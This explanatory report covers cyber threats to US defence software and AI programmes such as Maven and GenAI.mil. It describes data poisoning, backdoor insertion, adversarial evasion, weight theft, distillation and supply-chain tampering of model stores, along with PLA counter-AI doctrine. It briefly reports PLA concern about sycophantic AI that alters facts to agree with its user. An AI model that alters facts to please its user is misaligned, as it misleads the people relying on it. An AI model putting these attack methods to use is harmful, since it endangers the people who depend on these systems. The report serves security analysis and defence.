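# Cyber-security threats to large US Department of Defense software and AI programmes, and the cost of building them securely

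## Defence software and AI programmes and what they have to protect

The US Department of Defense runs the American armed forces and has about 3 million personnel. The current administration calls it the Department of War, although only Congress can formally change the name (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The department now relies on software for much of its work, including paying soldiers, keeping hospital records, guiding missiles and drawing the maps on which commanders follow a battle. A growing share of that software uses machine learning, which means that its behaviour comes from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote. Hostile states want to read, copy, disable or mislead these systems, so the department requires each one to have a security approval before it can run.

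For fiscal year 2025, the department asked Congress for about $64.1 billion for information technology and cyber activities, including $47.8 billion for unclassified systems. These figures come from the *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The unclassified figure understates software spending because some weapon programmes do not report it separately from spending on the weapon.

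### Three kinds of programme

Business systems handle pay, health care, contracting, supply and accounts. GAO reviewed 24 major ones, on which the department planned to spend $10.9 billion over fiscal years 2023 to 2025. A business system generally counts as major once its budget passes $250 million over five years. One of the 24 is the Healthcare Management System Modernization, which supplies the military's electronic health record. Such a system holds information about military personnel, and a supply or personnel system can show which units are short of parts or staff. Two of the 24 programmes had no approved cybersecurity strategy in March 2025.

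Weapon systems are used to fight, and command systems carry reports and orders between the forces fighting. According to Army Times (2026), GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 104 of the costliest weapon programmes, and the department plans to invest over $2.4 trillion in developing and buying its most expensive weapons. Most of that money is for things other than software, so the figure shows how much depends on weapon software but is a poor guide to what the software costs. One current weapon programme is the Air Force's Sentinel, a nuclear missile meant to replace the ageing Minuteman III. Weapon software runs inside hardware that may serve for decades, and a fault in it is harder to reach than a fault on an office server.

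AI systems are the newest group. The main ones are overseen by the Super Intelligence Office, which was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until November 2026. The new name marks no technical advance. It follows a presidential order in September that required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the announcement lists two programmes that the office supports, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform.

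Maven, the department's flagship programme, combines many feeds of intelligence and military data on one map, where staff can track targets and get suggestions of weapons to use against them. All the combatant commands, the large headquarters that run US military operations, use it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to a senior official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). The company Palantir built Maven, and the ceiling on its contract was $480 million in 2024 and is now about $1.3 billion through 2029.

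GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal through which staff use commercial language models for office work. It opened in December 2025 and now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, quotes an official who said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The two counts conflict, since a single week cannot have more users than the portal's whole history. Presumably the officials counted differently, or one figure was out of date. On either count, more than half the department has tried it.

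The boundaries between the three kinds are becoming less clear. Maven began as an intelligence tool, became a command system, and now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley, who heads the AI office, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). An intruder who once had to break into several systems to see all that information may now need to break into only one.

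### One machine learning system from data to update

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 with the narrow aim of building software to find objects and people in surveillance footage, so that analysts did not have to stare at a screen for 16 hours a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Such a detector is a useful example because it goes through all the usual stages of machine learning, and each stage contains something worth stealing or altering.

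Collection is the first stage. Drones, aircraft and satellites film the ground, and each recording is labelled with the time, place and sensor. An enemy who steals the footage can work out where American forces have been looking and how small an object their cameras can pick out. If enemies can add to the footage, they can plant doctored images before anyone has checked them. They can also capture or tamper with the cameras, radio links and storage hardware.

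People then label the footage by drawing a box around each vehicle or missile launcher in the frames and naming what is in the box. The detector learns only the categories on their list, so the list is worth stealing because it reveals what the military is looking for and what it has not thought to look for. Someone with access to the labels could also mark a launcher as a lorry a few thousand times, which is an example of data poisoning, the corruption of the data that a model learns from.

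In training, a program gives the model an image, compares the model's output with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times, and the weights come to hold everything the model has learned. A detector's weights may fit in a file small enough to carry out on a memory stick. A thief who has the file can skip the filming, labelling and computing needed to build the model, and can search without a time limit for images that the model gets wrong. A saboteur would target the training code or the weights themselves.

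Training also needs many specialised chips, and secrecy already limits where the department can use them. One official told Harper that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, which is why it has asked Congress to fund government-owned ones under a programme called AI Arsenal.

Engineers next test the model on images that they kept out of the training, then package the weights with the code and software libraries that the model needs, so that it will run the same way on any suitable machine. Anyone who steals the package has a model that is ready to use, and a tampered library inside it reaches every machine where the package is installed. The test images and scores also need protection, because anyone who can change either can get a faulty model through testing.

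Once the team deploys the package on a server or a small computer near the front, the model takes in live video and outputs boxes, names and confidence scores for the objects it detects. In a demonstration of Maven in March 2026, Stanley turned an object on the map into a "detection" with a few clicks and moved it into a workflow, where the system proposed courses of action and helped to pick the aircraft or weapon for the strike. The outputs are therefore close to a target list. An enemy who read them would learn what the Americans had found and could infer what they had missed. Altering them could redirect a strike. In an evasion attack, an enemy leaves the software alone and covers or paints a vehicle so that the model misreads it. An enemy can also capture a computer near the front with the model's weights still on it.

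A detector needs regular updates to stay accurate. One trained on desert footage will do worse over snow, and adversaries change their equipment and camouflage. The team therefore collects new footage, retrains the detector and sends out an update. The update channel is a valuable target because it carries trusted code into running systems. An attacker can also do damage just by blocking updates, since the old model will keep missing whatever it missed before. With every update, the team also has to check whether the earlier security approval still covers the system.

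GenAI.mil departs from this pattern at the start, because Google, OpenAI and xAI gathered the data and trained the models, mostly for other customers. The department has to take much of that work on trust. The department itself has to protect what staff type in, the documents the models read, the models' answers, and the "agents", which are programs that carry out a series of steps for a user. Staff had built 100,000 agents by the spring of 2026.

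### The basic terms of security

Security specialists sort nearly all of these losses under three properties.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes how Maven combines drone video and satellite imagery with troop records and data on logistics and supply chains. A spy with a working account could learn where units are and what they are running out of.

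Integrity means that data and software change only when an authorised person changes them. If an intruder moves the coordinates of a detection by a few hundred metres, a strike can hit the wrong building without anything on the screen looking unusual. Machine learning makes integrity the hardest property to protect, because nobody can tell from reading a file of weights that someone has made a harmful change.

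Availability means the system works when its users need it. Stanley has credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. This claim comes from an official speaking about a government programme, but a headquarters working at anything like that pace would struggle to go back to telephones and paper maps if the system failed.

Protecting one property can weaken another. The surest way to keep data confidential is to put it on a separate network with few users, but a soldier who needs the data may then be unable to get it.

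The department keeps classified information on networks separate from the public internet. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and JWICS carries top secret. Below these levels is controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings or medical records, which law or policy still requires the government and its contractors to protect. GenAI.mil has worked at this lower level so far, and officials plan to put its models on the classified networks as well. Systems in a commercial cloud are also assigned an impact level, from 2 for information fit for the public to 6 for secret, and higher levels require stricter safeguards.

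Each required safeguard is called a security control. It may be technical, such as encrypting a disk, or organisational, such as a rule on who may hold an administrator's password. According to GAO, those responsible for a department system first categorise it by sensitivity and then apply the matching set of controls from a catalogue. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, maintains that catalogue.

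An authority to operate (ATO) is the formal decision to accept whatever risk remains in a system and let it run. The authorizing official is the senior official who makes that decision and is accountable for it. For Maven, an order of March 2026 moved this role from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to the department's research and engineering branch. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) explains that the official approves a combination of people, procedures and technology for one particular mission, rather than the software alone. The same program used by different people for another mission needs its own ATO, though many contractors assume otherwise.

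### Insecure software and late software

Software is reviewed because of attackers, but review takes time, and a commander without a working tool is no better off if the cause is a review queue rather than an attack. Carroll, who writes for a think tank at Georgetown University, treats insecure software and slowly delivered software as comparable dangers. He quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that "a bunch of civilians had died" because fixes for known faults sat on a shelf waiting for an ATO. This is one person's belief about an incident without a name or date, so it is weak evidence of how much harm delays cause, but faulty software does stay in use until someone approves the fix.

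The late arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is a milder and better documented case. In June 2026, OpenAI expected it to launch there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It went live on 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. It is unclear whether the testing caused the delay, and the harm was probably small because staff had Gemini in the meantime.

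Maven, by contrast, has been criticised for moving too fast. The March order gave officials until the end of September to make it a permanent programme with its own budget line, and a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left "a lot of flaws in there on the security side". The official named no specific flaw and the Pentagon would not discuss the system, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

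Slow approval can reduce security as well as delay software, because some of the updates waiting for approval are security fixes. While a fix waits, any attacker who finds the flaw it corrects can exploit it.

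## Who attacks defence AI systems and what they want

Foreign states are the most important attackers because they can spend years on a single system and do not need to profit from the attack. A state that attacks a defence AI system usually wants to steal its design or data, gain access for use in a later war, sabotage the system, or deceive the AI in battle. The evidence is much stronger for some of these aims than for others, and most of the public evidence concerns China.

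### Stealing designs and data

A country that copies a finished design skips the failed experiments that led to it. It also learns how the original works, and so how to beat it. A think-tank report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2023) describes how Chinese organisations, including units of the country's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), hack American companies, universities and government agencies. According to the report, the hackers want to spare China the long research phase for new technologies and to improve its AI and data analysis.

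There is courtroom evidence of such theft for conventional weapons. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States to helping hackers steal data from defence contractors, including files on the C-17 transport plane. Theft of defence AI is harder to show, because victims may never notice that someone has copied a file of model weights, and have little reason to announce it if they do.

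The PLA reveals some of what it wants in public requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for decision-support systems of the same general type as Maven, including one that would match intelligence from many sources to a target's location. The PLA sees such systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This gives China a motive to steal Maven's design, but the requests are not evidence that it has done so.

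China also gets American AI without breaking into computer systems. The American Security Project's *Code War* (2023) describes a steady flow of AI tools from American companies to China's security, intelligence and defence agencies, some of it in the open. These tools have both civilian and military uses.

Distillation falls somewhere between buying a model and stealing one. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model on them. The copy is usually worse than the original but costs far less to make. A military also benefits because it can run the copy on a closed network, where the original's owner cannot monitor it or switch it off.

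OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models, and the PLA uses DeepSeek. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a report by two US House committees found that the PLA had explored running DeepSeek and other Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and operate agents. Chinese military researchers can therefore benefit from distillation even when a company did the copying. The size of the benefit is hard to judge because DeepSeek's engineers also did a lot of original work, and outsiders cannot tell which of the model's skills came from distillation. Distilling a commercial model would not reveal Maven's data or what American forces are looking for.

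### Getting in before a war

An intruder can break into a system years before a war, wait, and then shut it down or alter what it shows at the most damaging moment. The report on The Republic of Agora lists support for military campaigns among the purposes of Chinese hacking.

The evidence from civilian networks is stronger. In February 2024, US security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing for a conflict, partly because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. Military bases depend on the same power and water, but the intrusions are only indirect evidence of the threat to defence software.

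Russia has used such an attack at the start of a war. About an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

China also seems to be practising cyber-attacks with AI. The House committees reported that the PLA is interested in using commercial AI for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practice. The two committee chairmen want wider restrictions on Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger. A model that breaks into a practice network may still fail against a well-defended American one.

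### Sabotage

A saboteur can stop a system from working, but may gain more by making it slightly inaccurate, because people might trust it for months instead of abandoning it at once, as they would if it failed completely.

In May 2020, the Chinese military's official newspaper published an article whose author calls it normal in war to break into and damage an enemy's systems (PLA Daily, 2020). The author adds that AI algorithms built on large amounts of data are still vulnerable to poisoned data.

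US and Taiwanese publications also discuss corrupting the data behind rivals' AI. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, urges the United States to poison rivals' military AI in secret. An earlier Lieber Institute piece, *Attacking Big Data*, considers whether international law would allow operations to corrupt the data sets that China uses for AI research. Chang's *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, in a Taiwanese navy journal, recommends polluting the data behind the PLA's AI systems for wargaming.

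None of these writers documents a case of one state poisoning another's military model. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because such sabotage works best when the victim does not know about it.

In 2026, Iranian drones struck commercial data centres in the Gulf. It is unclear whether Iran was targeting AI in particular, but the strikes show that a state at war will attack the data centres that AI runs on.

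### Chinese writing on how to deceive an AI

Attackers can deceive an enemy without breaking into its systems, and they benefit if the enemy then wastes missiles on decoys, gives away its own positions or overlooks the real force.

China has a strong motive to get good at attacking defence AI systems. A New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found that military researchers fear American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). If China cannot hide its launchers, it cannot be sure of being able to strike back. Chinese officers have also watched the war with Iran, which a PLA Daily commentary called the first war to integrate AI into the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results (Liu, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's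 military*).

The Chinese term for countering this is "counter-AI warfare", and the ideas behind it had appeared in PLA Daily for years. In February 2020, a PLA Daily (2020) article on joint operations named data, computing power and algorithms as advantages that the PLA should build. In April 2021, another author in PLA Daily (2021) recalled how the Allies hid their plan to land in Normandy in 1944. They sent two reconnaissance planes to Calais for every one they sent to Normandy, and bombed targets in the same ratio, so that a German officer who counted carefully would reach the wrong conclusion about where they would land. The author predicted that this kind of deception would be used against machines as well as people.

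On 20 May 2025, PLA Daily published an article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie that proposed attacking an enemy's version of the three things China had wanted to build up in 2020. *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025) translates the article's title as "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare". "Intelligentized" is the PLA's word for warfare that relies on AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), published by the news site Defense One, reports that PLA Daily argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" is to hit all three targets at once.

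Attacks on data corrupt what an AI system learns from or the sensor input it receives. Troops can insert junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data. They can also use coatings and emitters to make a vehicle look like a different one to radar, heat sensors and cameras, and can even imitate the vibration of another vehicle's engine.

Attacks on algorithms exploit how a model makes decisions. The methods include logic tricks, specially crafted inputs, and interference with the "reward" signals that some AI systems use to measure how well they are doing, so that the system wastes time on useless searches. Other PLA analysts advise planners to test how an enemy's algorithms make decisions and then manoeuvre in ways those algorithms do not predict.

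Attacks on computing power can be "hard" or "soft". Hard attacks involve bombing or hacking data centres and the links between them. Soft attacks involve flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's computers use their limited capacity to filter it out and decisions slow down. Soft attacks seem more likely to work against a small computer near the front than against a large data centre with spare capacity.

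Singer and Graham also cite a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution, "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks among the soft methods. They do not name the researchers or describe any experiment in the study. Several of these methods are standard topics in civilian machine-learning research, so the list shows that PLA researchers know the field but gives little evidence of whether they can use these methods against an American system.

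### What China trains for and what it can do

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 Chinese articles for the research organisation RAND, describes PLA Daily as a primary way of communicating with the whole force. The newspaper's articles are not orders, however, and the review warns that what Chinese military academics publish may not match what units do.

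Exercises are better evidence. Defense One's main example took place at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red Force's commander had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. The sensors and AI-assisted targeting of the Blue Force, which plays the enemy, picked out the decoys. Blue opened fire in the dark and seemed to destroy Red's artillery in waves, but its fire showed Red where Blue's guns were. Blue then began to move its guns before Red could fire back, and the controllers stopped the exercise. By then, Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

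The exercise shows that the PLA practises this kind of trap, but it is much weaker evidence that the trap would work on American forces. Blue's AI was presumably Chinese, and Singer and Graham do not say how good it was. The exercise controllers decided who had lost what, and armies usually publicise exercises that went well. Dummy guns also fooled human gunners long before AI, so Blue might have fallen for these even without AI.

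Other PLA training also prepares for an enemy who tries to deceive China's machines. In August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and its pilots had to tell them apart. PLA Daily has also called for war games in which commanders receive bad advice from an AI and must notice and overrule it.

Chinese companies sell much of the equipment the articles describe. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that hides a vehicle from radar, infrared sensors and cameras, JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists devices that generate false target signals. The inflatable vehicles exist, but a catalogue doesn't show how often they would deceive an American detector.

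Fedasiuk's *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* reports that Georgetown University researchers reviewed 21,000 PLA equipment contracts from 2020 and found nearly 350 for AI. Many were for systems to jam, blind or hack the networks that connect American forces. Probasco and colleagues read later PLA requests and found the same focus on countering American strengths, especially ships, submarines and satellites. Most of those projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than finished weapons.

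According to Chinascope's summary, a People's Daily article of January 2026 concludes that electronic warfare with AI is moving from experimental theory to active deployment. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, so it has a motive to make this claim. Wang and colleagues, whose sources run to July 2025, found reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up decisions in battle or to make several machines work together. There is good public evidence that the PLA has a theory of counter-AI warfare, owns decoys and trains with them, but no public measurement of how well any of this works against an American model.

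Chinese writers also worry that the same attacks would work on China. Wang and colleagues found articles about hidden backdoors in the PLA's AI, and about fake signals, maps and videos that could mislead it. They also cite Kang and Li, two professors at the PLA Army Engineering University who fear that an enemy might attack China's computing centres or power plants. Kang and Li apparently also wrote the counter-AI article. If so, some of what American readers take for a plan of attack may also be a warning to China.

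According to Fedasiuk, PLA officers call data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of the American plan to connect all its forces, but none of the roughly 350 Chinese AI contracts was mainly about resilient networks or secure data sets. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June 2026 PLA Daily described AI that alters facts to agree with its user as a "severe threat", one that can arise without an enemy.

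Russia and Iran have published less theory, but there are some cases from real conflicts. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Nobody has published as much about how the Chinese decoys affect real models. Iran says it captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 by sending it false position signals. American officials blamed a malfunction, and neither side has published proof.

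### Why it matters that an enemy has a purpose

Defence AI can also fail without an attacker. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, describes a CNN investigation of the incident. According to that investigation, a chatbot had misidentified the cargo when an analyst used it to combine public information with secret intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer look revealed the mistake.

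That was an accident, and a second check caught it. Someone who wanted the Americans to board the ship would have tried to find out how analysts check such reports, and planted a false manifest and a few matching public documents to pass the check. Unlike an accident, an enemy looks for the weakest point in a system and changes approach when the defender fixes something.

The difference also affects what test results mean. Suppose a detector recognises 99 out of 100 vehicles in testing. If its errors are accidental, it will miss about one vehicle in a column of 100. But an enemy who discovers why it missed that vehicle, perhaps because of a certain paint pattern, can paint all 100 the same way. The detector's average test score is unchanged, but it no longer predicts how many of those vehicles the detector will recognise. If engineers retrain the detector to recognise the paint, the enemy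 can look for another pattern.

Tangredi (2021) argues in *Sun Tzu Versus AI* that commercial AI often cannot cope with deliberately falsified data, which everyone should expect in war. He therefore wants the Pentagon to rebuild its AI to military standards and invest in sensors that are harder to deceive. A former technology leader at the CIA writes in The Cipher Brief that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to guard against every possible attack.

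Searching for a weakness is difficult in war, so this last point, though true, is easy to overstate. The enemy usually cannot query an American model, may not know which model a drone is running, and has to make the trick work with real paint on a muddy vehicle, seen from an unknown angle and possibly by several kinds of sensor. Nobody tells the enemy whether the trick worked. Deception is much easier in an exercise like Zhurihe, where the controllers tell everyone what happened. Theft matters so much partly because an enemy with a stolen copy of the weights can search for weaknesses at home.

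### Do defence systems face more attacks than commercial ones?

Public evidence does not show that defence systems are attacked more often than others, which is one meaning of the heightened threat that people often cite when they argue for strict security in defence. Criminals and states constantly attack banks and cloud companies. The military keeps much of its evidence secret, and published counts are hard to compare because one organisation may count every automated scan of its network and another only successful break-ins. The earlier Lieber Institute piece cites incidents in the commercial sector to argue that the danger of attacks on AI is real.

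The attackers' resources are a better argument, but they do not separate the two groups neatly. States attack companies too, and the data centres that Iran struck were commercial. Some companies are also part of the defence system, so a state that wanted to corrupt GenAI.mil might well start with one of the companies that supply its models. Still, a military system has to withstand tactics that a bank rarely faces, such as jamming, decoys and the capture of its hardware, and keep working while the enemy uses several at once.

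Defence and civilian systems differ more clearly in their stakes. When a bank's fraud detector fails, someone loses money and can often get it back. A false detection on a targeting map can kill people, and the near-boarding of the Chinese ship could have started a fight between two nuclear powers. Lives also depend on some civilian systems, such as power grids and hospitals, so the stakes are a reason to protect any system whose failure could kill people, whoever owns it.

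Even if the military faces fewer attacks than a bank, it also has fewer chances to learn from them. A bank sees new kinds of fraud every day, loses a little money to each, and retrains its model. An enemy with a good way to fool an American targeting system has a strong reason to save it for a war. The system might run for years without facing a serious attempt at deception, then face the enemy's best one on the first day of fighting.

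## How attackers break into defence software, suppliers and development systems

Attackers can steal or sabotage much of what a defence AI programme owns through ordinary hacking, without knowing anything about machine learning. For example, an intruder with an administrator's password can copy a model's weights the same way they would copy other files.

### The stages of an intrusion

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), attackers typically begin by learning about the target and looking for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone get into the system or interfere with it. They may find one that the owner does not know about. Often they can use a known flaw instead, because owners can be slow to install patches, the updates that correct such flaws, and attackers can learn from a patch's announcement where the flaw is. In 2017 hackers got into the credit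 agency Equifax through a flaw for which a patch had been available for about two months, and exposed the personal data of over 145 million people.

Attackers may get in through a stolen password, an unpatched server, or an email attachment that installs malicious software when opened. Cutting a system off from the internet gives only limited protection, because people still carry data in on USB sticks and discs, and a weapon's radio and radar receivers take in signals from outside. The department also worries about insiders, who have an account, and "near-siders", who have no account but can physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a Navy ship.

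The first machine attackers reach is seldom the one they want. From there, they look for passwords that give them more access and for connections to other machines, and they may combine several flaws that would each do little harm alone. In 2013 hackers entered the retailer Target's network through a refrigeration and heating subcontractor. The payment system had no direct connection to the internet, but it shared a network with a less important system, which the hackers used to reach it and take data on 41 million customers.

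Intruders often log in with real accounts and use the same tools as administrators so that their activity looks like normal work. They may also set up a second entry point in case someone closes the first. The hackers who attacked the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, logged in with a contractor's credentials and stayed for at least 14 months. They took security clearance records on 21 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them.

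Attackers go through all these steps before they copy files out, alter them, shut something down, or wait inside the system for a war. Defenders therefore have several chances to stop an intrusion before it does much harm. Logs, which record a system's activity, often contain evidence of the intrusion, but somebody has to read them to find it.

### What authorised testers found

The department's red teams, testers who attack a system with permission, follow the same stages when they attack American weapons. GAO reviewed test reports from 2012 to 2017 and found that nearly all the major weapon programmes tested had flaws that could have crippled a mission. Programme officials had believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

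A two-person test team got into one weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Some of this took little skill. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and several looked up default passwords online that the programmes had never changed. In one case the programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the testers used the same flaws again to take control.

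Operators also often failed to notice intrusions. One test team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks, and operators missed another team that deliberately made its activity obvious. One system's intrusion alarm detected the testers, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

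GAO picked these examples from reports on systems it could not name, so they do not show how common each failure was, and the programmes may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. One test official objected that the time needed to guess a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years on it. The review still probably understates the problem, because the testers used basic to moderate techniques, well short of what an advanced state can do, and some programmes had never been tested.

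This is partly because the department paid little attention to the cybersecurity of weapons until about 2014. Patching is also slow. One programme was supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months, because a bad update that would only annoy email users could be catastrophic in an aircraft. Some weapons must return to certain places to be updated.

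The newest results look somewhat better. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic testing of weapons and reports to Congress, judged in fiscal year 2025 whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face in combat (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The office rated six as survivable, two as partly survivable and four as not survivable, with shortfalls mainly in cybersecurity. Over the previous nine years, it had rated only 30 per cent of systems as survivable. The improvement could easily be chance, because two fewer survivable ratings would have lowered the new rate to 33 per cent. The 12 systems were also only a small share of the 173 on the office's oversight list.

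DOT&E observed that red teams are finding it harder to get into the department's networks and stay there, based on more than 70 assessments, many of them during military exercises. But the office also thinks the red teams need more resources, so the difficulty may partly reflect the limits of the testers. Navy ships that worked with a team of cyber defenders reported more of the simulated attacks than ships had before. The office also ran nine missions to test physical security, and at several sites the testers found weaknesses that would let an intruder on the premises reach the networks.

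Much remains untested. Cyber testers could not examine some networks and subsystems, and DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations would withstand attack. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple radio attacks caused critical disruptions to missions, which suggests that testers who concentrate on internet connections would miss a lot. GAO's *Software Development* (2021) surveyed 22 major business programmes that were writing software, and only 15 reported testing their cybersecurity under operational conditions.

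GAO concluded in June 2026 that staff cuts at DOT&E since May 2025 limit how deeply and widely the office can oversee weapon testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). If DOT&E's next annual report lists fewer failures, that may be because the office examined less.

### Two real intrusions

Red teams write down everything they did, and real intruders try to leave no record, so official accounts of real intrusions have large gaps.

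In 2024 Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group best known for breaking into American telephone companies, got into the network of one state's Army National Guard. The hackers had access for about nine months, from March to December, according to Scripps News' *Salt Typhoon hack targeted National Guard computer networks, DHS memo says*. The public knows about the breach mainly from a memo that the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office wrote on 11 June 2025, which a transparency group obtained through a freedom of information request. Defense One (2025) published extracts.

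They took administrators' credentials, network diagrams and a map of locations. According to longer extracts on the news site MeriTalk, they also collected the network's data traffic with its counterparts in every other state and at least four territories. Most of this is more useful for breaking into other networks than for learning about troops. Salt Typhoon has used stolen files that way before. In early 2024 it took configuration files from several government and infrastructure organisations, and at least one later helped hackers exploit a flaw in another agency's network, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS Warns Salt Typhoon Hack Could Expose National Guard, State Networks*.

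Officials have not named the state whose network the hackers entered. It is also unclear how the hackers first got in, or whether they used what they stole to enter any other state's network.

The other intrusion was at a defence industry organisation that the government has also not named. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps organisations respond to attacks, worked on its network from November 2021 to January 2022. *Impacket and Exfiltration Tool Used to Steal Sensitive Information* (2022), which CISA published with other agencies, concluded that several skilled and persistent groups had probably broken into the network, and that some of them had been there for a long time. The attackers moved through the network with a free, publicly available toolkit and stole sensitive data with a custom program.

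The hackers had reached the organisation's email server by mid-January 2021, about ten months before CISA arrived, according to Vumetric's *Hackers stole data from US defense org using Impacket, CovalentStealer* (2022). The investigators could not establish how the hackers had first got in, and an organisation that does not know how intruders entered cannot be sure it has shut them out.

### Attacks through suppliers and build systems

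In a supply-chain attack, hackers break into a supplier to reach its customers. They can use the supplier's access, as the Target hackers did, or corrupt the supplier's product. Corrupting the product is harder, but a single corrupted product can reach thousands of customers.

The build system is a good place for attackers to alter a supplier's program. It is the set of computers that turns source code into a finished program, packages it and adds a digital signature. The signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a customer's computer check that the program came from the supplier and hasn't changed since it was signed. If attackers alter the program before the build system signs it, the altered version carries a genuine signature.

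By September 2019, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside the systems of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. They planted a program that watched the build system and, whenever it was building Orion, swapped in a file with hidden code and then put the original back. SolarWinds's programmers could therefore read the source code and see nothing wrong. From March 2020 the company sent out signed updates that contained the hidden code. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and those who followed the usual advice to update promptly were the most exposed.

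The hackers followed up on only a small fraction of those customers, about 100 companies and nine federal agencies by the White House's count. This probably helped them stay undetected until December 2020, when the security company FireEye found the hidden code while investigating a break-in on its own network. The US military was a SolarWinds customer, but the Pentagon said at the time that it had found no evidence of a break-in on its networks.

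A model store, from which servers and field computers fetch approved models, offers attackers the same advantage. An attacker who breaks into one computer near the front and replaces its detector's weights affects only that computer, and only until the next update. If the attacker replaces the weights in the store, every computer that fetches the update gets the bad version, and a technician who wipes an infected machine and reinstalls the model will put the bad version back. A store can record a digital fingerprint of each file, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. But that does not help if the attacker can also change the recorded fingerprint, or tampered with the training before the file reached the store.

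For some purposes, the running system is still the better target. A spy who wants to know where American units are today has to get into the system that holds today's data. Hidden code on a classified network would also struggle to send data back to the attackers, whereas the code in Orion could contact its makers over the internet. Code on a classified network could still do damage, for example by shutting the system down on a set date.

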